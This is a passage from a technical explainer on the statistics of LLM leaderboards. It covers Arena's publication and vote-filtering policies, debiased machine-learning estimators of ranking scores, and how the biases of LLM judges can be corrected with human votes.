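The new rules don't fix selective publication. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Under the current policy, companies can still withdraw unreleased models, whose results remain private. Arena had said in its defense, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. At a minimum, Arena could publish the number of versions tested beside each preliminary score, so that readers could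 estimate the bias from luck.

The dispute about unequal sampling is partly about fairness. Singh and colleagues found that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Even with weighting, models with few votes have less precise scores, and their makers receive less data.

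LMArena also disputed an early claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the data, saying the right figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. In the current version of the paper, the two kinds of open model together account for 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains.

Outsiders may find the ranking harder to check now than under the 2025 policy, in which LMArena promised to share all the vote data behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Arena now says it releases "a fraction" of its data and that anyone can audit the leaderboard with it. Outsiders can use a fraction of the data to test the method, but not to reproduce the published scores or see which votes Arena left out.

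### Votes that Arena removes

Arena discards some votes. People can try to manipulate a public leaderboard by casting votes that don't reflect their preferences, and research on Arena suggests that a few hundred such votes could change the top ranks. Arena limits automated voting and removes votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. It also removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. In July 2025, Arena said these made up under 4% of votes.

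These filters can improve the data, but they affect the ranking in different ways. Arena also limits how many votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The limit doesn't depend on which model won, so the removed votes are missing at random. But it changes the mix of prompts, so common questions count for less than they do in real use. That makes sense if one person sends the same prompt repeatedly, but less so if thousands of people have the same question.

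The filter for anomalous voters depends on how people vote. Removing someone who clicks at random brings the ranking closer to real preferences, but removing someone with unusual but sincere tastes moves it further away. Arena could help readers judge the filter's effect by publishing the ranking with and without it. When Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, it reported minimal changes in rank but said that scores could change more on boards with fewer votes.

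### When a few votes decide first place

Even if every vote is sincere and none is missing, a model's lead may depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Arena's dataset had 57,477 votes, which form 1.65 billion pairs, so trying every possible set was out of the question. They used an approximation instead:

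1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much the leader's margin over a rival would change if each vote counted slightly less.
3. Remove the votes that support the margin most.
4. Refit the scores to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

In the earlier example where A wins 55 of 100 votes, the second step estimates that each of A's wins adds 1/55, or 0.018, to its lead in log-odds. The lead is 0.20, so removing 11 wins should reverse it, and it does, leaving A with 44 votes to B's 45. When many models are compared, surprising results have the most influence because they differ most from the fitted win probabilities.

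The last step uses an exact fit, so any reversal it finds is real. The search can miss a smaller set that would also work, so the counts in the table are upper limits.

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena text | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
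| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Arena's text board, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The two leaders must have had nearly equal scores, because removing two surprising losses from a model with 5,000 votes would raise its score by only about a third of a point.

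MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was the most stable of the language model datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because it had expert judges and better questions. The questions seem the more likely reason, since MT-bench was also fairly stable with an LLM judge. But MT-bench compares only six models, so its leader may simply have been further ahead of the runner-up.

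This sensitivity differs from sampling error because Huang and colleagues deliberately removed the votes that mattered most. When they removed 1% of votes at random, Arena's text leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders of the other datasets kept it every time.

A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. If A beats B by 5,098 votes to 4,902, the difference is significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, but removing 196 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, leaves the two tied. With a million votes, removing about 0.2% of them could eliminate a lead that just passes the test. A small percentage in the table is therefore not evidence of bad votes or a faulty method.

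The test is more useful for finding votes to inspect. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 assess the two votes that decided first place, and it classified them as atypical of what users would prefer. But a model that wins 95% of its battles against weak opponents still loses 5%, and some of those losses will look odd. If Arena deleted votes because they were surprising, votes would no longer be missing at random, and the strongest models' scores would be too high.

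## Debiased machine learning for ranking scores

If votes are missing at random once we know the prompt, we can correct for an uneven mix of prompts. Suppose half of all prompts ask for code and half for poems, and model A beats model B on 80% of code prompts and 40% of poems. A's overall win probability is 60%. But if 90% of the votes on this pair come from code prompts, A wins 76% of the votes. To recover the 60%, we can estimate A's win probability for each kind of prompt and average the two estimates with equal weight, since each kind makes up half of all prompts.

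Real prompts differ in too many ways for us to count the votes separately for each kind, so we need a model that predicts the win probability from the prompt. A model that adds up the effects of a few labels, like the one Avelar Menendez and colleagues use, misses effects that depend on a combination of labels. For example, a language model may handle long prompts well only when they involve code. Boosted decision trees and neural networks can learn such patterns without anyone specifying them in advance. They can also predict the verdicts on pairs that nobody compared.

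Frauen and colleagues use such predictions in DMLRank, a method for estimating any GARS (a known ranking formula F averaged over prompts). "DML" stands for debiased machine learning, a set of statistical techniques for getting valid confidence intervals from the predictions of flexible models.

### Why predictions can't simply replace votes

The obvious approach is to insert the predicted win probabilities μ̂(x) into the ranking formula and average over the n prompts:

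plug-in estimate = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> F(μ̂(x<sub>i</sub>))

Any error in the predictions then carries over into the scores. Flexible methods make systematic errors partly by design, because they smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise. If there are few votes on poems, the method may predict that A wins 50% of them instead of 40%, because the code votes pull the prediction up. The plug-in estimate of A's overall win probability is then 65%, even if the predictions for code are exactly right. Smoothing is sensible for predicting single votes, but it causes plug-in bias in the scores because errors in the same direction don't cancel when averaged.

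More votes reduce this bias, but with flexible methods the bias often shrinks more slowly than the standard error. With a large dataset, the estimate can therefore be many standard errors from the truth.

A second problem with the plug-in interval is that it ignores error in the predictions. Its width depends only on how much the predicted scores vary from prompt to prompt. If the method predicts a 60% win probability for A on each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is zero and the interval is the single number 60%, whether the method was trained on ten votes or a million.

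### Correcting the predictions with votes

Now suppose we choose 100 of the 1,000 prompts at random, ask people to compare the answers, and find that they prefer A on 50. The prediction error on each vote is the result minus the predicted probability, so it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 when A wins and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 when B wins. The errors add up to 50 × 0.4 − 50 × 0.6 = −10.

Each prompt had a 10% chance of getting a vote, so each vote stands for ten prompts. Dividing the summed error on the prompts with votes, −10, by 0.10 gives a total error of −100 over all 1,000 prompts, or −0.10 per prompt. The corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

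As a formula, the corrected win probability for one pair is the average over all prompts of

μ̂(x) + (S/π(x)) × (Y − μ̂(x))

Here S is 1 if the prompt has a vote on this pair and 0 otherwise, π(x) is the selection probability, and Y is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Among prompts of a given kind, a share π(x) have a vote, and dividing by π(x) compensates for those that don't. The second term therefore equals μ(x) − μ̂(x) on average, and adding this to the prediction μ̂(x) gives the true win probability μ(x). This holds however bad the predictions are, as long as the votes are missing at random and we know the selection probabilities.

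Ranking scores need one more factor, because F converts win probabilities into something else. The full debiased estimator of Frauen and colleagues is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ F(μ̂(x<sub>i</sub>)) + Σ<sub>j≠k</sub> (S<sub>i,jk</sub>/π̂<sub>jk</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)) J<sub>jk</sub>(μ̂(x<sub>i</sub>)) (Y<sub>i,jk</sub> − μ̂<sub>jk</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)) ]

The new factor, J<sub>jk</sub>, measures how much the scores change when the probability that j beats k changes slightly. It is the derivative of the ranking formula with respect to that probability, and it converts an error in the probability into an error in the scores.

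The derivative of the Borda score is constant. With three models, A's Borda score is the average of its two win probabilities, so an error of 10 percentage points in its win probability against B changes the score by 5 points. The derivative of A's log-odds against B is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is A's predicted probability of beating B. This is 4 at 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%, so votes on lopsided pairs can produce very large corrections. In Rank Centrality, changing one win probability alters the walker's movements among all the models, so the derivative depends on all the predicted win probabilities.

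Some ranking formulas don't have a usable derivative. If we count only the match-ups that a model wins with probability above 60%, a small change in a win probability usually doesn't change the count, so the derivative is zero and the estimator makes no correction. The worst match-up score has a kink wherever two rivals tie as the most difficult. Frauen and colleagues offer smooth versions of both.

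Medical statisticians have long used the same kind of estimator to measure the effect of a treatment. A patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so one of the two outcomes is always missing, just as most verdicts are missing for each prompt. We can still estimate the average effect, because doing so doesn't require both outcomes for any single patient.

### The influence function and the standard error

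To find the standard error, we need to know how much each prompt and its vote can move the estimate. The influence function measures this:

φ = F(μ(X)) − θ + Σ<sub>j≠k</sub> (S<sub>jk</sub>/π<sub>jk</sub>(X)) J<sub>jk</sub>(μ(X)) (Y<sub>jk</sub> − μ<sub>jk</sub>(X))

The first part, F(μ(X)) − θ, is the difference between the scores on this prompt and the overall scores. The sum is the contribution of any votes on the prompt. Adding one record to n others moves the estimate by roughly φ/n. The average of φ is zero, and the variance of the estimate is the variance of φ divided by n.

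In the example, we estimate φ by inserting the prediction of 0.60 and the corrected value of 0.50:

| Prompts | Number | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 900 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.1 |
| A wins | 50 | 0.1 + 0.4/0.10 = 4.1 |
| B wins | 50 | 0.1 − 0.6/0.10 = −5.9 |

The squares of these values average 2.59, so the standard error is √(2.59/1,000), or about 0.05. The 95% interval for A's win probability runs from about 40% to 60%, whereas the plug-in method gave only a single number.

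Each prompt has one influence value for each model's score. We subtract B's value from A's on every prompt and use the variation in these differences to calculate the standard error of A's lead over B. This accounts for the covariance between the two scores. Frauen and colleagues also use the covariances to compute simultaneous intervals.

They prove that, in large samples and under their assumptions, no other regular estimator of the same target has a smaller variance unless it makes further assumptions about the win probabilities.

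### When predictions make the estimate more precise

The 900 extra prompts did not improve the estimate in this example. The human votes alone, with 50 wins in 100, give an estimate of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.05. A constant prediction cancels out of the corrected estimate. If we predict c on every prompt, the average error on the votes is 0.50 − c, and adding it to c gives 0.50 whatever c is.

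Predictions help only if they distinguish prompts on which A tends to win from prompts on which it tends to lose. With accurate predictions, the variance for one pair is

(1/n) × [ variance of μ(X) + average of μ(X)(1 − μ(X))/π(X) ]

Suppose that A's win probability is 90% on half the prompts and 10% on the rest, so that it averages 50%, and that the method predicts both correctly. The first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, so the standard error falls from 0.050 to 0.033. Without predictions, we would need about 236 votes instead of 100 to be equally precise.

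This is an optimistic case, since for most pairs of closely ranked language models, the win rate probably varies less from one kind of prompt to another. If A wins between 45% and 65% of votes on every kind of prompt, even perfect predictions hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the variation comes from people disagreeing about the same kind of prompt. Most of the gain then comes from correcting the mix of prompts.

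### Cross-fitting

The correction works only if the prediction errors on the votes are typical of the errors elsewhere. A flexible method can memorise the votes it learns from. It would then predict 100% for every prompt on which A won and 0% for every prompt on which B won. The errors on those prompts, and therefore the correction, would be zero even if the predictions for the other 900 prompts were badly wrong.

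Cross-fitting prevents this:

1. Split the prompts at random into several groups, or folds.
2. For each fold, train the prediction method on all the other folds.
3. Use it to predict the win probabilities in the fold it hasn't seen.
4. Combine the predictions from all the folds and compute the debiased estimate.

We then correct each prediction with a vote that was not used to fit the prediction method, and every vote still contributes to the final estimate. If the selection probabilities are unknown, we estimate them in the same way.

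The folds need to be independent for this to work. If one person casts 30 votes in one conversation and we split them across folds, the method can learn that person's tastes from some of the votes and predict the others unusually well. Keeping each person's votes in one fold would be safer. When computing the standard error, we should also add up each person's influence values before squaring them.

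### What remains after the correction

The debiased estimate can still have some bias, which statisticians call the remainder. Frauen and colleagues show that its size is at most proportional to a sum over pairs of two terms:

(prediction error)² + (prediction error) × (error in the selection probability)

Both terms are products of errors, so they are small when the errors are moderately small. If each error shrinks faster than n<sup>−1/4</sup>, the products shrink faster than n<sup>−1/2</sup>, the rate at which the standard error shrinks. At n = 10,000, n<sup>−1/4</sup> is 0.1 and n<sup>−1/2</sup> is 0.01. The intervals can therefore be valid even when flexible methods converge fairly slowly.

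The second term appears when we have to estimate the selection probabilities. In the example, suppose we estimated that each prompt had a 12.5% chance of a vote when the true chance was 10%. The correction would be −0.08 instead of −0.10, and the estimate would be 0.52. The bias of 0.02 is the prediction error of 0.10 multiplied by 20%, the share of the correction that we missed. If the predictions had been right, the wrong selection probability would have caused no bias.

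If we know the selection probabilities, for example because we chose the prompts and pairs at random ourselves, the second term is zero. The first term comes from the shape of the ranking formula. The correction treats the formula as a straight line through the prediction, with slope J. The Borda formula is a straight line, so its first term is zero. The log-odds formula is curved, so its slope changes between the prediction and the truth, which makes the correction slightly inaccurate.

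The table shows the effect for one kind of prompt, on which A's true win probability is 70%, a lead of 147 points. The results are averages over repeated samples of votes, with the selection probabilities assumed known.

| Predicted win probability | Corrected win probability | Plug-in lead | Corrected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 70 points | 143 points |
| 75% | 70% | 191 points | 145 points |
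| 80% | 70% | 241 points | 132 points |
| 90% | 70% | 382 points | −4 points |

The corrected win probability is right in every row. The corrected lead is close to 147 points when the prediction is moderately wrong, but a prediction of 90% makes the derivative so large that the correction eliminates A's lead. Fixing this requires better predictions. More votes with the same predictions wouldn't help, because the table already shows averages over repeated samples.

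If the scores are based on pooled win probabilities, we can avoid this problem by changing the order of the steps. We first correct the average win probability, which gives 70% in every row, and then convert it into a lead of 147 points. This doesn't work if the target is the average of the log-odds on each prompt, as in the version Frauen and colleagues use. We would then need to correct the win probability on each prompt separately, and a prompt has at most one or two votes.

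### Coverage in simulations

Frauen and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes, so that they could calculate the true scores. The simulation had three models, a few numerical prompt features, and votes that could be wins, losses or ties. The win probabilities depended on squared and wave-shaped functions of the features, which a simple additive formula would miss. The plug-in and debiased estimators used the same predictions from LightGBM, a program that fits boosted decision trees. The table shows how often their nominal 95% intervals contained the true score over 100 runs.

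| Ranking target | Estimator | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | Plug-in | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Borda score | Debiased | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Rank Centrality | Plug-in | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Rank Centrality | Debiased | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | Plug-in | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | Debiased | 90% | 85% | 90% |

The plug-in intervals did not contain the true value in at least four out of five runs. Using more prompts didn't fix this, because the intervals narrowed along with the errors. The correction also reduced the average error of the estimates by 48% to 64%.

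The debiased intervals worked well for the Borda score and, apart from slightly low coverage at 1,000 prompts, for Rank Centrality. The Bradley-Terry intervals covered the true value too rarely. With 100 runs, 90% coverage could be a chance deviation from 95%, but the average over the three sample sizes is 88%, which is very unlikely to be chance. The squared prediction error and the steep derivative of the log-odds are plausible causes, but the experiment doesn't isolate them. Until the cause is known, a Bradley-Terry lead whose interval only just excludes zero deserves some suspicion, even with this method.

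The simulation was also easier than real leaderboard data. Every pair had at least a 5% chance of being selected, whereas most pairs on Arena are far rarer. Each outcome also had some minimum chance of occurring, and people could compare more than one pair on the same prompt. Good coverage with three models is necessary for the method to be credible, but it doesn't establish that the intervals would be valid with hundreds of models.

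### The cost of assuming Bradley-Terry

The debiased estimator for the Bradley-Terry projection does not use the product rule, so it wastes information if the rule is true. Frauen and colleagues therefore derived a second, restricted version that assumes the Bradley-Terry model holds on every prompt. It has the same structure, but its derivatives differ in a way that lets votes on one pair inform the scores of other models.

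To compare the two versions, they simulated four models on 2,000 prompts and added a cycle of strength γ to the log-odds. At γ = 0 the Bradley-Terry model was true, and the restricted version had the smallest error. When the Bradley-Terry model was false, the unrestricted version did better than both the restricted version and the plug-in estimator.

The result supports the unrestricted version when cycles are strong, but it is weaker evidence about Arena. The smallest nonzero γ was 0.5, which turns an even match into a 62% win rate, and the largest was 4, which turns it into 98%. Human votes show little evidence of cycles, and none of cycles that large. The comparison also measured error against the log-odds projection, which the restricted version doesn't estimate when the Bradley-Terry model is false. If the departures from the product rule are small and votes are scarce, the restricted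 version could still be better.

### A demonstration on older Arena votes

Frauen and colleagues also applied the method to the older set of 32,980 Arena prompts with 20 models, using one battle per prompt. They described each prompt by 100 numbers summarising its words, the estimated probability that it was toxic, and its position in the conversation. LightGBM then predicted the probability of each of four outcomes: a win for the first model, a win for the second, a tie, and "both bad".

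The plug-in scores were fairly close to the debiased ones, so plug-in bias may not have been a big problem here. But the plug-in intervals had almost no width, unlike the debiased intervals. Replacing the word summaries with OpenAI text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a prompt, left the overall results much the same. The pattern was similar in the human votes on MT-Bench, with 2,396 comparisons of six models.

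Nobody knows the true scores of these models, so the demonstration can't show whether the debiased intervals contain them. But we can still conclude that the plug-in intervals are too narrow. If all pairs had been compared equally often, each model would have had about 3,300 battles, and the standard error of its win rate would have been about 0.9 percentage points, ignoring ties. Good predictions can reduce this somewhat, but they can't remove the uncertainty from people disagreeing about similar prompts.

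We also can't tell how much the machine learning improved the ranking. The Arena experiment tried only two LightGBM settings, compared with 30 on MT-Bench, and its results were presented as a demonstration of the method rather than as a leaderboard. If the word summaries barely predict which model wins, the debiased Borda scores are close to those we would get by weighting the human votes alone. Comparing the widths of the intervals from the two approaches would be a useful check.

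### Rare pairs and votes that aren't missing at random

Frauen and colleagues identify rarely shown pairs as a key practical limitation. If a pair has a 0.1% chance of a vote, each vote on it has a weight of 1,000, and a few unusual votes can dominate the correction. Setting a minimum for the estimated selection probability is one remedy, but it brings back some of the plug-in bias. With a minimum of 1%, each vote on this pair has a weight of 100 instead of 1,000, so the correction removes only a tenth of the prediction error. The narrower interval would look better but wouldn't account for the remaining nine-tenths.

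If voters have never compared two models, there are no votes to correct the prediction for that pair. Arena's main board includes many models that Arena retired before it added others, so an unrestricted estimate of all the Borda scores isn't possible. The method is better suited to a group of current models that Arena still pairs with one another, or to an evaluation whose organisers choose the pairs. Those organisers can also choose selection probabilities that make the scores more precise.

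If votes aren't missing at random, the correction can make a good estimate worse. In the earlier example, 55% of people preferred A, but A got only 46.6% of the recorded votes because B's supporters were more likely to vote. If a method correctly predicted 55%, its prediction would appear 8.4 percentage points too high when compared with the recorded votes, and the correction would lower it to 46.6%. The debiased estimator uses the recorded votes as if they represented everyone's preferences, so better predictions can't prevent this kind of error. Frauen and colleagues suggest calculating a range of possible scores under weaker assumptions, but leave this to future work.

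### Semiparametric Bradley-Terry methods

Another approach keeps the Bradley-Terry model but lets the scores vary flexibly with the prompt. Statisticians call this approach semiparametric because it specifies how scores determine win probabilities but leaves open how the scores depend on the prompt. *Efficient Inference for Covariate-adjusted Bradley-Terry Model with Covariate Shift* (Li and Li, 2025) uses the same kind of correction as DMLRank to estimate averages of these scores.

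Their target doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. On each prompt x, they define the scores θ<sub>j</sub>(x) by

Σ<sub>k≠j</sub> ρ<sub>jk</sub>(x) [ σ(θ<sub>j</sub>(x) − θ<sub>k</sub>(x)) − μ<sub>jk</sub>(x) ] = 0

This condition requires each model's fitted wins to equal its true expected wins on each prompt. Maximum likelihood satisfies the analogous condition in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The weights ρ<sub>jk</sub> determine how much each pair counts. The analyst chooses them, so the target needn't depend on how often the leaderboard showed each pair.

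When the Bradley-Terry model is false, these scores differ from the log-odds projection in DMLRank. With equal weights, they put B 26 points ahead of A in the three-model example, while the projection puts B 55 points ahead. The two methods estimate different quantities, so they can disagree even when both have valid intervals.

Li and Li also show that if the Bradley-Terry model holds on each prompt, we need votes on only K − 1 pairs, provided that they link all K models. For Arena's 427 models, that is 426 pairs instead of 90,951. The product rule can hold on each prompt but fail after pooling all prompts, or hold after pooling but fail on individual prompts. In the earlier example with code and poems, it held for each kind of prompt but not overall. With votes on only those 426 pairs, we couldn't test the per-prompt assumption, because the pairs would form no closed loops.

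The method can also produce scores for a new mix of prompts. Suppose that half of Arena's votes involve code, but 90% of a company's prompts do. The company supplies a sample of its own prompts, which don't need votes. The method averages the predicted scores over those prompts, then weights the corrections from Arena's code votes by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the other corrections by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The resulting scores measure performance on the company's mix of prompts more directly than the overall leaderboard does. This works only if Arena has votes on every kind of prompt that the company uses, and if people's preferences on a given kind of prompt are the same on Arena and at the company.

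Other work uses "semiparametric" for different problems. *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (Spokoiny, 2025) studies the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with many competitors, without prompts or machine learning. Its "plug-in" estimator targets one competitor's score and inserts preliminary estimates of all the others.

In general theory, estimating all p scores on a leaderboard together requires an effective sample size much larger than p, and inference such as confidence intervals requires one much larger than p<sup>2</sup>. Spokoiny shows that for accurate estimates of each individual score, the effective sample size only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of p, which explains a surprising result published in 2023. With 427 models, the square is about 182,000 and the logarithm is about 6. The number of votes needed also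 depends on which models are compared and on unknown constants in the theory. But these figures suggest that having hundreds of models doesn't by itself make Arena's intervals for individual scores invalid, as long as the Bradley-Terry model is right.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) leaves the distribution behind the comparisons unspecified, whereas Bradley-Terry assumes it is logistic. This would help if one score per model were adequate but the logistic function converted score gaps into the wrong win probabilities.

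## Using LLM judges alongside human votes

The debiased estimator can correct predictions from any source, including an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Judges are much cheaper than human voters. An evaluator can replace human voters with a judge, correct the judge's verdicts with a smaller number of human votes, or use the verdicts as one of several inputs to a learned predictor.

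Suppose an LLM judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A 65% of the time. The usual 95% interval for A's win rate is 64% to 66%. If only 55% of people prefer A, this narrow interval misses the human preference rate because it estimates how often the judge prefers A.

### How a judge's biases shift the scores

The best-documented biases concern position, length and model family. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer more than 99% of the time, even though it saw each pair in both orders. Judges differ in which position they favour. The position effects estimated in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) imply that Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, while DeepSeek-chat would choose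 the second about 92% of the time.

The same researchers gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content. It always chose the more elaborate answer and, in a separate test, the one with formatting. But it marked answers down for obvious filler, so it seems to reward looking substantial more than length. A judge may also favour answers from its own model family.

We can add such biases to the Bradley-Terry formula:

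log-odds(judge picks a over b) = θ<sub>a</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub> + c(x<sub>a</sub> − x<sub>b</sub>) + κ

Here θ is quality, x is a trait such as elaborateness, c is the weight the judge gives that trait, and κ is the advantage of the answer shown first. If we leave c out when fitting the verdicts, each score converges to θ + cx instead of θ.

Suppose people prefer B to A by 50 points, but the judge favors elaborate answers by 87 points, and A's answers are always elaborate and B's never are. The fitted scores put A ahead by 37 points. After 10,000 verdicts on this pair, the interval for A's lead runs from about 30 to 44 points, far from the true value of −50.

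Liu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with known position, length and family biases. When the fit omitted the biases, coverage of its 95% intervals fell from 55.3% with 1,000 verdicts to 36.3% with 10,000. When the fit included them, coverage stayed between 94.4% and 95.2%, but only if the standard errors also accounted for the dependence between verdicts on the same prompt. Treating those verdicts as independent reduced coverage to about 83%.

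### What we can learn without any human votes

Several judges can partly check one another. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, gave each judge k its own sensitivity γ<sub>k</sub>:

P(judge k picks i over j) = σ(γ<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>))

A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random, so its verdicts hardly affect the scores. The verdicts determine the scores s only up to a shift and a change of scale, because doubling every score and halving every γ leaves all the probabilities the same.

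This weighting can improve a ranking. On Arena data with 20 models and ten judges, it moved GPT-4 from third place to first and raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. In simulations with judges of unequal sensitivity, the coverage of an unweighted Bradley-Terry fit fell as the number of verdicts grew.

γ measures how strongly a judge follows the ranking implied by the whole panel's verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure correctness. The method has no term for shared biases, so if most judges favor elaborate answers, that preference becomes part of the ranking, and the judges who have it most strongly may get the most weight.

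The panel can also outvote a judge who is right. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a coding question. Answer A is terse but correct, and B is polished but has a fatal bug. An expert judge picks A 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each pick it only 15% of the time. A's pooled win rate is therefore 31%, and more verdicts make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Sensitivities can't fix this, because the expert disagrees about the order, not just the size of the gap. Yu and colleagues add terms for systematic disagreement, which reveal the split, but someone still has to decide which judge to believe.

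Position bias can also make a judge's sensitivity look misleadingly low. Suppose a judge with γ = 1 picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If one answer is better by 1 unit of log-odds, this judge picks it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, whereas a judge without position bias would pick it 73% of the time. Swapping the order removes the advantage of being first, but the judge still looks much less sensitive than it is.

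Liu, Liu and colleagues show that when two answers are nearly equal in quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity is its true sensitivity multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the chance of picking the first answer minus the chance of picking the second. In this example D is 0.8, so the judge appears to have 36% of its true sensitivity. On real verdicts, adding a position term raised Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67. On MT-Bench, adding the term moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1, which matches the order given by 1,689 human votes.

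### Why length is harder to correct than position

We can estimate position bias from verdicts alone because the same two answers can appear in either order, but each answer's length is fixed. In the formula with c, adding δx to the quality of every answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether long answers win because they are better or because the judge favors length.

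Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing c and refitting the quality scores left the likelihood exactly the same, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Any "debiased" score from such data depends on an added assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

The result is about individual answers, each with one fixed length. Arena's style control can estimate a length coefficient because each model's answers vary in length, but part of that coefficient may still reflect quality.

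The original problem returns for a trait that a model always has, such as its family. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe two families with one judge and one model each. If both judges split their verdicts evenly, the models may be equally good and the judges fair, or the first family's model may be better and both judges biased against it. A judge from a third family would help distinguish these cases, since it would split evenly in the first and pick the better model 73% of the time in the second.

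The correction for length helps when length is irrelevant to quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which the number of true statements, not the amount of elaboration, determined quality. Correcting the verdicts of Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of the five best answers it found from 50% to 82%. But on SummEval, a set of summaries that people had scored, longer summaries were better, and the same correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

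One remedy is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. Because the content is the same, the verdicts identify c. Another remedy is to collect a few trusted comparisons and use the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But with ten comparisons it allowed only 34% of the helpful corrections, and with 40 it allowed 59%.

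Stronger judges needed less correction. Most of the leading models among the 15 judges found all five of the best answers without it. But this test measures how well a judge recognises true statements, not how well it predicts what people like. LMSYS found that human voters also favour longer answers, so completely removing a judge's preference for length could make it worse at predicting votes. A judge that replaces human voters needs to share their preferences, and checking this requires human votes.

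### Prediction-powered inference for one win rate

Prediction-powered inference uses human votes to correct the judge and the judge's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. Suppose we have votes Y on n prompts, where Y is 1 if the person prefers A, and judge verdicts f on the same prompts. We also have verdicts on N other prompts from the same population. The estimate of A's win probability is

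p̂ = λ × (average f on the N prompts) + average of (Y − λf) on the n prompts

The expected values of the two terms are λE[f] and E[Y] − λE[f]. They sum to E[Y], so the judge's bias cancels for any fixed weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the previous section's correction applied to a single pair, and setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary share of human votes.

The variance is

[Var(Y) − 2λCov(Y, f) + λ²Var(f)]/n + λ²Var(f)/N

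Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = Cov(Y, f)/[Var(f)(1 + n/N)]

At this weight, the variance is Var(Y)/n multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between votes and verdicts. As with DMLRank's predictions, the gain depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the differences between prompts.

In the example, suppose the judge picks A on 65% of the 10,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts that also have human votes, the judge picks A 66% of the time and people pick A 55% of the time. The judge and the voter agree on 75% of these 500 prompts, which gives a correlation of about 0.50 and a best weight of about 0.5.

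| Estimate | A's win probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 65% | 0.5 points |
| Human votes only | 55% | 2.2 points |
| Both, λ = 1 | 54% | 2.2 points |
| Both, λ = 0.5 | 54.5% | 1.9 points |

Giving the judge's verdicts full weight adds as much noise as it removes. With the best weight, 500 votes plus the judge's verdicts are about as informative as 650 votes alone. This gain is useful but small, given that the judge supplied 10,500 verdicts and agrees with people three times out of four.

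### From win rates to ranks

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to whole rankings. The method combines a small set of human comparisons with a large set of judge comparisons and gives each model a rank set, which is a set of possible ranks. In large samples, the rank sets contain the true human ranking with at least the chosen probability. In tests on Arena votes with three strong LLM judges, rank sets based only on a judge's comparisons were often inconsistent with human preferences.

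Standard prediction-powered methods assume that the choice of prompts and pairs doesn't depend on earlier votes. Arena breaks this assumption when it shows leading models more often. PP-Rank, a method by Sargent and colleagues, handles such choices by dividing each correction by the probability with which the platform selected the pair at that moment:

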